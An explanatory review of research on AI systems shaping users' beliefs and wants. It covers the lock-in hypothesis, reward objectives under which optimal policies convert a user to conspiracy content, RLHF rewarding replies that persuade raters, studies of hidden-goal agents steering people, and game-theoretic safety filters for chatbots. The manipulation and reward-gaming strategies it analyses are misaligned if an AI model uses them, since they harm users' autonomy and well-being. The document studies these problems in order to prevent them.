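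### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to beliefs. It suggests that chatbots learn people's opinions, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened opinions, until a population is stuck with a false belief.

In one mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Everyone gets a new, noisy observation in each round. The AI also learns from the people's current beliefs, giving them weight $\lambda_1$, and the people learn from the AI's belief with weight $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each person mistakenly treats the AI as an independent source, although its belief already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence again as if it were new. On each round trip from people to AI and back, the weight of old evidence is multiplied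 by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$.

If this product is 1 or less, the estimates converge to the truth. If it is above 1, the old evidence grows exponentially while new observations accumulate steadily, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With a product of 1.1, evidence from the first round counts about 117 times after fifty round trips. The threshold looks easy to cross, since with 100 people it takes only a little more than 10% trust in each direction. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

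The theorem shows that the group misses the truth but not by how much, and the error can be tiny. With 100 people, equal trust in both directions and a product of 1.1, the model's equations give a final belief whose typical error is about 2% of the error in a single observation, because people's early mistakes mostly cancel out. The group's certainty is still unjustified, and it would stop the group from adjusting if the facts changed. A population can be badly wrong only if its members start with a shared error, which averaging can't remove. The model excludes this case by assuming that their errors are independent.

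Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in natural language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy acting as the authority read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents revised their views. On each of the four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. At most, this shows that this kind of convergence can happen. The agents had instructions about how far to trust the authority and got no new evidence from outside. Because every participant was the same model, some of the convergence may also reflect that model's biases.

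WildChat is a public collection of conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers used it to measure the diversity of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They asked whether diversity fell over time and whether its trend bent downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since that version would have learned from more recent human data.

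The answer to the first question was mixed. Diversity on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The second result was more consistent, with a significant downward bend at all three version changes that could be tested. An analysis that followed heavy users individually and controlled for other factors showed a decline in all six measures of diversity, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance at $p=0.07$.

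Even a clear bend would be weak evidence for the loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways. If it were more reluctant to discuss politics, for example, people would raise fewer political ideas with it, and diversity would fall on the day of the switch even if the model had learned nothing from its users. Less varied messages are also very different from a false belief that nobody can change. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure why the drops occur. They suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies for randomly chosen people, which would at least separate the effect of the replies from everything else that changes on a release date.

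## What to optimise when the AI can change what users want

In the retraining example, users ended up wanting twice as much reassurance as before, and the developer's measure of error could not show whether that was bad for them. The same problem can arise within one long interaction. A system trained to satisfy a user over many steps can raise its score by supplying what the user wants or by shifting the user towards wants that are easier to supply. A developer who objects to the shift has to decide whether to rely on the user's judgement from before the change or after it.

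### Wants as part of the state

The standard model of a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, dynamics and a reward function that scores each step, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the state has two parts. One is $s$, the situation outside the user's head. The other is $\theta$, the part of the user state that affects how the person judges what the AI does. The dynamics cover both:

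$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each $\theta$ that the user could come to have brings its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps that happen when the user has a different $\theta$. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some. Alice's earlier and later reward functions give the order different scores, and the model doesn't specify which score to use. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have.

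### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. His scores are:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

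Suppose the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The first video costs 100 points, because natural Bob is the one watching it. Every later video earns 100 from the new Bob. Over $H$ steps, constant influence therefore earns $100H-200$ and doing nothing earns $10H$:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always influence Bob | −100 | 0 | 100 | 800 |
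| Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

With three or more steps, the best policy in this example is to change what the user wants. Recommender systems trained on clicks over long periods have roughly the same objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

One could argue that Bob's −100 is too low. If he hates the thought of spending years as a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the number of years. Over 100 steps, it would have to exceed 8,900 points to protect him. Carroll and colleagues reply that if natural Bob can raise his figure to get his way, converted Bob can raise his too, and the two could keep doing so indefinitely.

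The totals also treat a point from one Bob as worth the same as a point from the other. The paper's appendix has an example where this causes a bigger problem. At first, a user gives the AI 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. Once influenced, the user scores more generously, giving 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing them. The user prefers that the AI do nothing both before and after being influenced. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the user until the last step earns 185. A chatbot that makes sceptical raters more trusting gains approval in the same way, without giving anyone more of what they want.

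### Why Bob's original wants don't settle it

A natural fix is to score every step by what the user wanted at the start. Later changes in those wants can't affect the score, so the AI seems to have no reason to cause them. This protects Bob only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first met him, it would keep showing him conspiracy videos. If he then began to lose interest on his own, the AI would draw him back in.

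Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In a more ordinary example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Long-term training on those preferences teaches the chatbot to encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them. Asking him again later may not help, because a locked-in user may ask for more of the same.

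Scoring by initial wants can even push people away from those wants. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he scores every day of it at −10.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob when he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and for Derek before he has written anything.

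| Objective | Whose wants score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The user's at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
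| Constrained real-time | The user's at that step, but the AI must not alter how wants develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The user's at that step, with no thought for later steps | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged | One standard that the developer picks | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the user could come to hold | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

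The real-time objective permits any influence that eventually gains more reward than it loses. The final objective permits more, because it ignores what the user thinks along the way. It favours converting Bob even in a one-step interaction, since Bob, once converted, scores his own conversion at 100. For Derek, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that he admires poets again when he makes the final judgment. Standard RLHF is somewhat similar. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so a reply can earn a good score by persuading the rater. These matches between objectives and training methods are loose, and Carroll and colleagues list the simplifications behind them.

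The natural-shifts objective lets people's wants change at their own pace, which avoids the worst of lock-in. But it does not reward the AI for helping someone change for the better, and it still permits influence that the person's natural wants would favour, as Derek's do. The constrained objective forbids changing the user's wants at all, which would rule out therapy chatbots and any AI tutor that tries to interest a pupil in the subject.

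A myopic system has no incentive to influence users for a later reward, but it will still influence them whenever doing so increases its immediate reward. Optimising a privileged objective allows any influence that meets the chosen standard. This works well if the developer chooses a good standard, but otherwise it imposes one person's idea of a good life on everyone else.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the user could come to hold. It then rules out any remaining policy that could be improved by one standard without getting worse by another. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Staying stuck is the worst outcome by Taylor's current standard and by the standards Taylor would hold as a cook or as a teacher, so the AI may push Taylor towards either career.

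Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that this test is trivial because inaction always meets it. Inaction does always pass the first part, but it fails the second for Taylor, since both careers beat it by every standard. They are right that the test is very conservative, though, since inaction is the only policy that passes for Bob and Derek. Another problem is that "every standard the user could come to hold" includes standards that only manipulation could produce. If a sufficiently bad tutor could make a pupil hate learning, good tutoring would fail the test because that hypothetical pupil would reject it.

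The strongest challenge to the whole list is the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, so every formula in the table treats the two cases alike. Any objective that gets Diana moving would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, yet many people would want the AI to nudge her and leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour may be impossible to identify from the mathematical structure of the problem.

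### How far ahead the AI plans

Converting Bob increases total reward only from the third step, so a developer could try to prevent it by shortening the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it means that influence with a large initial loss of reward isn't worthwhile. A long horizon can make both kinds worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of problems in which the user has two possible sets of wants and can't go back after changing. If the average reward per step after the change can beat the best average without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy under the real-time objective influences the user. This holds however large the initial loss of reward is, because the loss occurs only once.

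A short horizon can also leave later harms out of account. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimises one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to make people addicted, which takes too many steps for a short-horizon system to learn. In one constructed example from the paper, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer therefore can't assume that either lengthening or shortening the horizon makes a system safer.

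It can be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender that picks each video by its predicted effect on how long the user will keep watching in that session can end up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session, even though it appears to plan only one step. This happens if the developer keeps retraining the predictor on the resulting sessions and the predictions are accurate enough. Meta's predictor of whether a user writes again within ten minutes is a signal of this kind, with a horizon of about ten minutes.

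### Remedies from recommender systems

Two earlier papers tried to remove the incentive to change users without first deciding which wants are good. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. They trained a network on records of what users saw and picked, to infer each user's current wants and predict how these would change next. Running the network with a different recommender forecasts how that recommender would change users' wants.

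The forecast needs something to compare it with. The researchers used two baselines, the user's initial wants and the wants the user would have developed with a recommender that showed random items. They called changes close to such baselines *safe shifts*. If $u_t$ describes the user's wants and $x_t$ the item they pick, engagement is $u_t^\top x_t$, and the new training objective gives each pick the score

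$$u_t^\top x_t \;+\; u_0^\top x_t \;+\; (u_t^{\text{random}})^\top x_t$$

One proposed objective gives a recommendation a high score only if it would suit the user's earlier preferences, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, as well as their current ones. The test of this objective used simulated users who behaved more predictably when they had certain preferences, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users towards those preferences.

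| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial wants | Value by wants under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with the new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by serving items that had slightly negative value under its users' original preferences. The new objective fixed this, although the higher sum is unsurprising because the system was trained to raise it. Engagement fell by 30%, which the paper describes as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

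The forecasts also overrated the worst system. When the researchers trained the ordinary long-horizon recommender inside the learned model of users and evaluated it with the same model, the estimated sum was 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the systems correctly, which is enough to choose between two recommenders but not to certify that one of them is harmless.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it ought to be like and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method cuts the causal path that runs from the AI's action, through the delicate part, to the reward. To do this, the developer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some harmless default.

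Their illustration is a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but somebody is standing in it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The modified agent values the short way as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to bring them about. (The agent has no incentive to fish anyone out, either.)

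An AI with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. In their own simulated recommender, users' preferences fail this condition because users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Beliefs may well be unstable in the same way, since the flattering chatbot in the simulations of delusional spiralling changed users' beliefs without having that goal.

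Both methods depend on knowing what the user would have been like without the AI's influence. For a recommender, a random selection of items is a rough stand-in. Nothing similar exists for a chatbot, because random replies would be useless. Comparing with no chatbot at all would require knowing what someone like Allan Brooks would have believed by himself. The 2024 paper also classifies both methods as versions of the natural-shifts objective, so they have the same difficulty with Derek.

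### Helping without a formula

Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful, and they suspect that no straightforward solution exists. The best reply to this pessimism is their own observation that people help their friends, children and patients every day in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences should take priority.

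The reply is convincing about Bob and Diana. Anyone who hears the two stories can tell them apart using facts that the numbers omit, such as whether Diana hired the trainer, whether the videos are true, and whether either of them could have said no. The eight failures all involve formulas that use only reward, and a formula that used more information might do better. Carroll and colleagues answer that for an open-ended assistant, nobody could list all such facts in advance and ask users about them. That also seems right, but human helpers can't list them either, and they still manage to help people.

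The comparison with a friend is weaker for training, which tries out millions of conversations and keeps whatever raised a score. The experiments with simulated users showed that chatbots can learn manipulation this way without anyone intending it. Training also needs some score, and choosing one decides whose wants count, even if the developer hasn't thought about it. So the reply supports aiming for acceptable behaviour instead of a perfect objective, but it is a weak argument for leaving the choice of score unexamined.

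The objectives may be more useful for detecting problems than as targets to optimise. The 2022 paper suggests using its measures to flag a recommender for investigation if it moves people far from the baselines. Another option is to set hard limits on a few clear harms, without trying to account for users' other wants.

### Legitimate influence

If the numbers can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, the difference may lie in how the change comes about. Philosophers argued about this before chatbots, mostly over *nudges*, the small changes in presentation that governments use to steer people's choices. In the 2024 paper's summary, Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off, a test that converting Bob would pass. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have produced that approval, and requires the person's agreement both before and after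 the nudge. ParetoUD extends that idea to long interactions.

Pettigrew's test is less strict than ParetoUD in that it relies on the person's overall judgement, which can give weight to what they want at other times. Tired Diana might hate the nudge and still agree that, all things considered, she would like the trainer to keep nudging. This gives the right answer more often, but somebody has to ask her for that judgement, because the momentary reactions that most systems collect can't replace it.

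Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should govern the process. They divide preferences into layers, from passing urges through goals and identity to values, and let the AI pursue the user's well-being only within limits. The AI must not cause too much conflict between the layers, and the user must not end up rejecting what happened. They also cap how much the AI may change someone's preferences in total and how fast it may do so.

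They call this a sketch, and some parts are stronger than others. Approval at the end has the same flaw as the final objective, because Bob approves once he has been converted. The caps avoid this flaw because they apply whatever the user comes to think. But a cap on the size of a change can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and Diana's and Bob's changes are the same size. A limit on the speed of change would at least give people time to notice what was happening and talk to someone else about it.

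*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks what a developer should do when people give different answers to the same moral question at different times. If the later answer reflects more careful thought, the AI should follow it, and training could give recent answers more weight. If people are just inconsistent, training should treat the variation as noise. Developers can't tell which is the case from the answers alone, because they also need to know why someone changed their mind. The AI itself may have caused the change, in which case giving recent answers more weight would also reward the AI for causing it.

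The most usable criterion comes from research on robots that adapt to their users. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), influencing people can be ethical if it helps them towards their own goals, if it is done openly, and if they know enough to refuse and are free to do so. The first condition still requires deciding which goals are the user's own. The other two concern how the AI influences people, and a developer can check them before anyone's wants have changed. For example, a trainer that Diana chose and can switch off meets both, but a feed that covertly shows Bob conspiracy videos to increase its later reward meets neither.

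Transparency can't depend on users noticing the influence themselves. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) measured how people rated their options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to AI agents, some with hidden goals. The agents with hidden goals could steer people towards harmful choices even without being told which tactics to use, yet participants rated them and the neutral agents similarly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation, and uses shifts in people's beliefs to judge whether it helps. The timing of these warnings probably matters, because someone like Bob, who has already come to like the videos, has little reason to heed one.

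## Safety as a game between an AI and an unpredictable user

With hard limits on a few clear harms, a developer doesn't have to rank everything a person might come to want. But it is still hard to know whether the AI can keep within those limits when it can't predict what the user will do. Bajcsy and Fisac treat this problem as a mathematical game in which the AI chooses replies that keep the user out of harm, and an imaginary opponent chooses the user's behaviour to bring harm about. Real users rarely want to hurt themselves, but the opponent is a device for finding the worst case. Engineers use the same device when they design collision avoidance for aircraft, assuming that the other aircraft may do anything within set limits on its thrust and angle of attack.

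### Three states instead of one

The popcorn example put everything that mattered into one state. The game divides it into three, each with its own rule for getting from one step to the next (a prime marks the next step):

$$\begin{aligned}
s' &= f^{\text{world}}(s,\ a^{\text{AI}},\ a^{\text{H}})\\
(z^{\text{H}})' &= f^{\text{user}}(z^{\text{H}},\ o^{\text{H}},\ a^{\text{AI}},\ a^{\text{H}})\\
(z^{\text{AI}})' &= f^{\text{AI}}(z^{\text{AI}},\ o^{\text{AI}},\ a^{\text{AI}},\ a^{\text{H}})
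\end{aligned}$$

The world state $s$ covers outside facts, such as which bowl is in the microwave. The user state $z^{\text{H}}$ (H for human) covers the user's beliefs and intentions. The AI's internal state $z^{\text{AI}}$ is its running summary of the interaction, such as the list of numbers a language model computes from the conversation so far. Each $f$ is one part of the dynamics. The actions $a^{\text{AI}}$ and $a^{\text{H}}$ are mostly messages, though a user's action can also be a thumbs-up or a purchase. The observations $o^{\text{H}}$ and $o^{\text{AI}}$ are what each side learns from outside the conversation, such as a friend's remark or the result of a web search.

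When the child reads "take a bowl", the user state changes, because the child now assumes that any bowl will do. The world state changes when the metal bowl goes into the microwave. The chatbot's internal state changes when it receives "done, what now?". The software can inspect only this internal state, so it has to infer the other two from it. Bajcsy and Fisac treat the internal state as implying a set of world states and a set of user states that are still possible. After "done, what now?", the possible world states include kitchens where the bowl is metal, glass or ceramic.

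### What counts as failure

The true failure set, $\mathcal{F}^*$, contains every combination of world state and user state that violates a critical need. Since the AI can't see either of those states, Bajcsy and Fisac add a substitute, $\mathcal{F}^{\text{AI}}$. It contains the internal states in which the AI assesses that the user *may* be in failure. The safety requirement uses the substitute:

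$$z^{\text{AI}}_t \notin \mathcal{F}^{\text{AI}} \quad \text{for every time } t$$

Someone still has to specify what counts as failure. Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to do this, which differ in whether everyone shares a need and whether anyone states it outright.

| Way of specifying failures | Whose need | Stated outright? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | Everyone's | Yes | A developer's list of harmful or illegal outcomes |
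| Common sense | Everyone's | No | Not being electrocuted |
| Direct feedback | One person's | Yes | A user reports a severe food allergy |
| Need reading | One person's | No | The AI notices that a topic distresses a user, perhaps because of past trauma |

Common sense may be the easiest of these to get from a language model, since GPT-4 identified the bowl as unsuitable when asked, though Bajcsy and Fisac describe that evidence as anecdotal.

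The two individual methods matter more for psychological harm, but they are also less reliable. Direct feedback depends on users recognising the harm, and Allan Brooks would probably not have told ChatGPT that what he believed was a great discovery was harming him. Need reading doesn't require users to recognise the harm, but it does require software to guess at things they have chosen not to disclose. A wrong guess could make a chatbot avoid a subject the user wants to talk about.

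### What the user might do

The opponent can choose only from a set of user actions, written $\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{\text{H}}(z^{\text{AI}})$, that the designer specifies for each internal state of the AI. The safety guarantee covers the actions in this set. This assumed range of user behaviour can extend from only what a sensible person would do to everything a person could do. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer might leave out reckless acts, where someone knowingly does something harmful.

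Whether an AI counts as safe depends largely on the range of user behaviour considered. If the range includes a child who microwaves a metal bowl straight after a warning, no message about popcorn is safe, and neither is refusing to answer, since the child may microwave the bowl anyway. If the range excludes that child, adding the words "microwave-safe" is enough. A claim that an AI is safe is therefore partly a claim about its users, and it doesn't cover anyone who behaves outside the range.

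Bajcsy and Fisac propose building the range of possible user responses by asking a language model to generate many of them. But role-playing models tend to be more predictable than people, so their samples could leave out the odd behaviour that matters most.

### The safe set and its value function

The safe set contains every internal state from which the AI can still avoid failure:

$$\Omega^* = \{\, z_0^{\text{AI}} :\ \exists\, \pi^{\text{AI}}\ \ \forall\, \pi^{\text{H}}\ \ \forall\, t \ge 0,\ \ z_t^{\text{AI}} \notin \mathcal{F}^{\text{AI}} \,\}$$

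There must be at least one AI policy $\pi^{\text{AI}}$ that avoids failure at all later times against every user policy $\pi^{\text{H}}$ within the assumed range. The AI must choose its policy without knowing which user it faces, but its actions can depend on what the user has done so far.

To find the safe set, Bajcsy and Fisac use a *margin* $\ell$, a number that measures how far an internal state is from failure and is negative in failure. The *safety value function* gives the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can:

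$$V(z_0^{\text{AI}}) = \max_{\pi^{\text{AI}}}\ \min_{\pi^{\text{H}}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(z_t^{\text{AI}})$$

A state belongs to the safe set if its value is zero or more.

This differs from adding up rewards. Suppose the margins over four steps are 3, 1, −1 and 4. They sum to 7, but the value is −1 because the user was harmed at the third step and nothing afterwards makes up for it. When the AI maximised Bob's total satisfaction, by contrast, his later enthusiasm for conspiracy videos outweighed his first objection.

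Nobody could check every possible future one by one, so the method works backwards with a recursive equation:

$$V(z) = \max_{a^{\text{AI}}}\ \min_{a^{\text{H}}\in\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{\text{H}}(z)}\ \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $z$ is the AI's present internal state and $z'$ is the next one, which depends on both actions and on the observation $o$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_o$ means an average over observations. The value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of what comes next. The AI picks its reply to maximise this value, and the opponent then picks the user's response to minimise it. That order suits a chat, because people read a reply before they react to it.

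### Dependence in five stages

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) divides a person's relationship with a chatbot into five stages. At stage 0, the chatbot is a tool. At stage 1, the user attributes thoughts and feelings to it, and at stage 2, they adapt their behaviour to the social role they see it playing. At stage 3, their emotional attachment extends into daily life. At stage 4, the chatbot has displaced human relationships, which the paper counts as failure.

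Picano and Niyato give each move between stages a probability. The example here keeps their stages but asks only which moves are possible. It also assumes, for now, that the AI knows the user's stage and learns nothing from outside the chat. There are two kinds of reply:

- After an ordinary reply, the user stays at the same stage or rises by one.
- After a protective reply, such as encouragement to see friends, a user at stage 1 or 2 stays or falls by one, and a user at stage 0 stays there. A user at stage 3 stays or *rises*, perhaps because someone that attached takes the reply as a rejection.

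Here the margin is the number of stages left before failure, and −1 at failure itself. One can solve the equation by setting each stage's value to its margin, then applying the equation repeatedly until no value changes. In the first round, stage 3 drops from 1 to −1, because either reply could be followed by a rise to stage 4. In the second round, an ordinary reply at stage 2 becomes unacceptable, because it could lead to stage 3. A protective reply can't lead any higher, so stage 2 keeps its value of 2 and the calculation ends.

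| Stage | Margin | Value after an ordinary reply | Value after a protective reply | Value of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 (failure) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The safe set is stages 0, 1 and 2. The AI can reply normally at stages 0 and 1, but has to start protecting the user at stage 2. A check that looks only one step ahead would test whether the next message could bring the user to stage 4. That can't happen from stage 2, so the check would allow an ordinary reply there. It would first flag a problem at stage 3, when neither reply can rule out failure. The car still at full speed 60 metres from the queue is in the same position.

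In the worst case, a user at stage 2 never falls back to stage 1, and the AI has to give protective replies for as long as the relationship lasts. The value function doesn't penalise this, because it measures only distance from failure.

Now suppose the designer decides that a protective reply at stage 3 never leads to a rise. The user then stays at stage 3, which keeps its margin of 1 and joins the safe set. The AI can also reply normally at stage 2, because it can now safely hold the user at stage 3. In this version the one-step check makes the same decisions as the full calculation. Similarly, in Picano and Niyato's simulations, a filter that looked one step ahead could perform about as well as longer planning when protective replies worked well, but planning ahead helped more when they worked poorly.

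Both versions have the same replies and stages. They differ only in an assumption about how attached people respond to being pointed towards their friends, and that assumption determines whether a large group of users counts as safe.

The equation also holds if every stage has a value of −1, but this solution is wrong because it would mean that no stage was safe. The correct answer is the largest solution, which the calculation finds by starting from the margins and only ever lowering them. This is easy with five stages, but a real chatbot has far too many internal states for a table, so developers have to train a network to approximate the values. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a group that includes Bajcsy and Fisac, points out that standard reinforcement learning can't be applied directly to this kind of equation. The paper uses a version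 that gives the future a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, this version is a one-step check, and it approaches the full calculation as the weight approaches 1.

Approximation also weakens the guarantee. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare but catastrophic failures would remain possible.

### A guarantee about the AI's estimate

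The safety requirement applies to the AI's internal state, not to the user's real condition. It protects the user if the truth is always among the possibilities that the internal state allows for, and if the AI counts a state as failure whenever any of those possibilities is harmful. If the truth is not among them, the AI can meet the requirement at every step while the user comes to harm. An AI that never suspects harm has an empty failure set, so every state is in its safe set and it looks safer by this measure than a more perceptive AI.

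Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, showed the problem on a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The robot had a safety filter, software that replaces an action when it predicts later harm. The filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials when the robot had only an ordinary camera, but succeeded in all 20 trials when it also had a heat camera.

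Accuracy alone would have made the ordinary camera look adequate. A classifier using its images labelled 87% of moments correctly, but mostly because the wax was usually at a safe temperature. Kim and colleagues estimated that the ordinary images contained 22% of the information needed to tell safe moments from unsafe ones, while the heat images contained 80%. Accuracy is misleading for the same reason in tests of whether a chatbot can spot rare psychological harm, since a classifier that labels every user as fine will nearly always be right.

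A second experiment dealt with harm that is obvious once it happens but hard to foresee. The robot tilted an opaque bottle of rice. Its camera could show spilled rice, but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, a model using only the camera had rated a spill as unlikely. The popcorn conversation resembles this experiment, because a fire would be obvious but the bowl is out of sight, while hidden distress is more like the wax.

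An optimistic prediction model is especially dangerous here. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that it makes the safety value overconfident, so the filter intervenes late when prompt action matters most. The problem gets worse in unfamiliar situations, where these filters can miss even kinds of failure they were trained to prevent, according to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025).

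### Users who look the same

Better training can't always prevent a safety filter's errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that if two real situations produce the same internal state, a filter has to treat a proposed action the same way in both. When the action is harmful in only one of them, the filter will either allow a harmful action or block a harmless one.

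Suppose 100 children write "done, what now?" and five of them have used a metal bowl. The chatbot can protect those five only by interrupting all 100. Mootz and colleagues measure this problem as the share of safe actions that a filter would have to refuse in order to catch every unsafe one in its data. In this example, the share is 100%. They also distinguish information that the software discarded from information it never received. A better model can recover only the first kind, so it would not help here, because the children never mentioned the bowl.

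Unlike the filters in that paper, a chatbot can ask the user a question. Asking "What is the bowl made of?" separates the two groups and takes only one extra message. The game allows this because the AI's policy can respond to the answer. Asking works only if the assumed range excludes children who answer wrongly.

Stages of dependence are harder to ask about. In Picano and Niyato's simulations, the software's best estimate of the stage was wrong in about 44% of turns when it used the whole conversation, and in about 65% when it used only the latest message.

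The staged example shows how such uncertainty restricts a cautious AI. Suppose the AI knows that a user starts at stage 0 but can't tell the stages apart afterwards. After one ordinary reply, the user could be at stage 0 or 1. After two, stage 2 is also possible. A third could take the user to stage 3, so the AI has to switch to protective replies. Each of these might leave the user at the same stage, so stage 2 always remains possible. The AI therefore gives two ordinary replies and then only protective ones, which preserves the guarantee but makes the product one that nobody would want to use.

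### Harm that nobody reports

Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that an AI may be unable to detect some of the harm it does. In their example, a chatbot writes a racist microaggression and gets no sign of its effect on the user. They therefore base the requirement on the AI's own assessment of failure, which makes the requirement possible to check but leaves such harm just as hard to detect.

Psychological harm can stay hidden because users keep it to themselves or because it develops only after they close the app. A user in a delusional spiral may even sincerely report feeling wonderful. If the AI treats every state that could involve hidden distress as a failure, its safe set will be nearly empty, but if it waits for visible signs, it may detect the harm too late to prevent it.

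Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes in the world. For instance, a shopping assistant fails if the user's bank balance drops below their monthly cost of living. This is a clear improvement where someone records the outcome, as a bank does, but no equivalent record exists for dependence.

Kim and colleagues' partial remedy is more promising for a chatbot. They used the heat camera while training the robot's model of the world, then removed it. The robot became safer with only the ordinary camera, but also more cautious. A developer could similarly train a chatbot on volunteers' conversations and their answers to well-being questionnaires weeks later. The chatbot would then have to detect signs of those outcomes from the text alone, so this can help only to the extent that the text contains them.

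### Worst cases and averages

The definition of the safe set rules out failure at every later time and doesn't involve probability. But the recursive equation averages over observations, so the two don't quite match.

The difference can be large. Suppose an assistant can read its user's calendar. After each ordinary reply at stage 2, there is a 5% chance that the calendar will show a string of cancelled plans, which moves the AI's estimate to stage 3. Otherwise the estimate stays at stage 2. Using the values from the table, the average is

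$$0.95\times 2 + 0.05\times(-1) = 1.85$$

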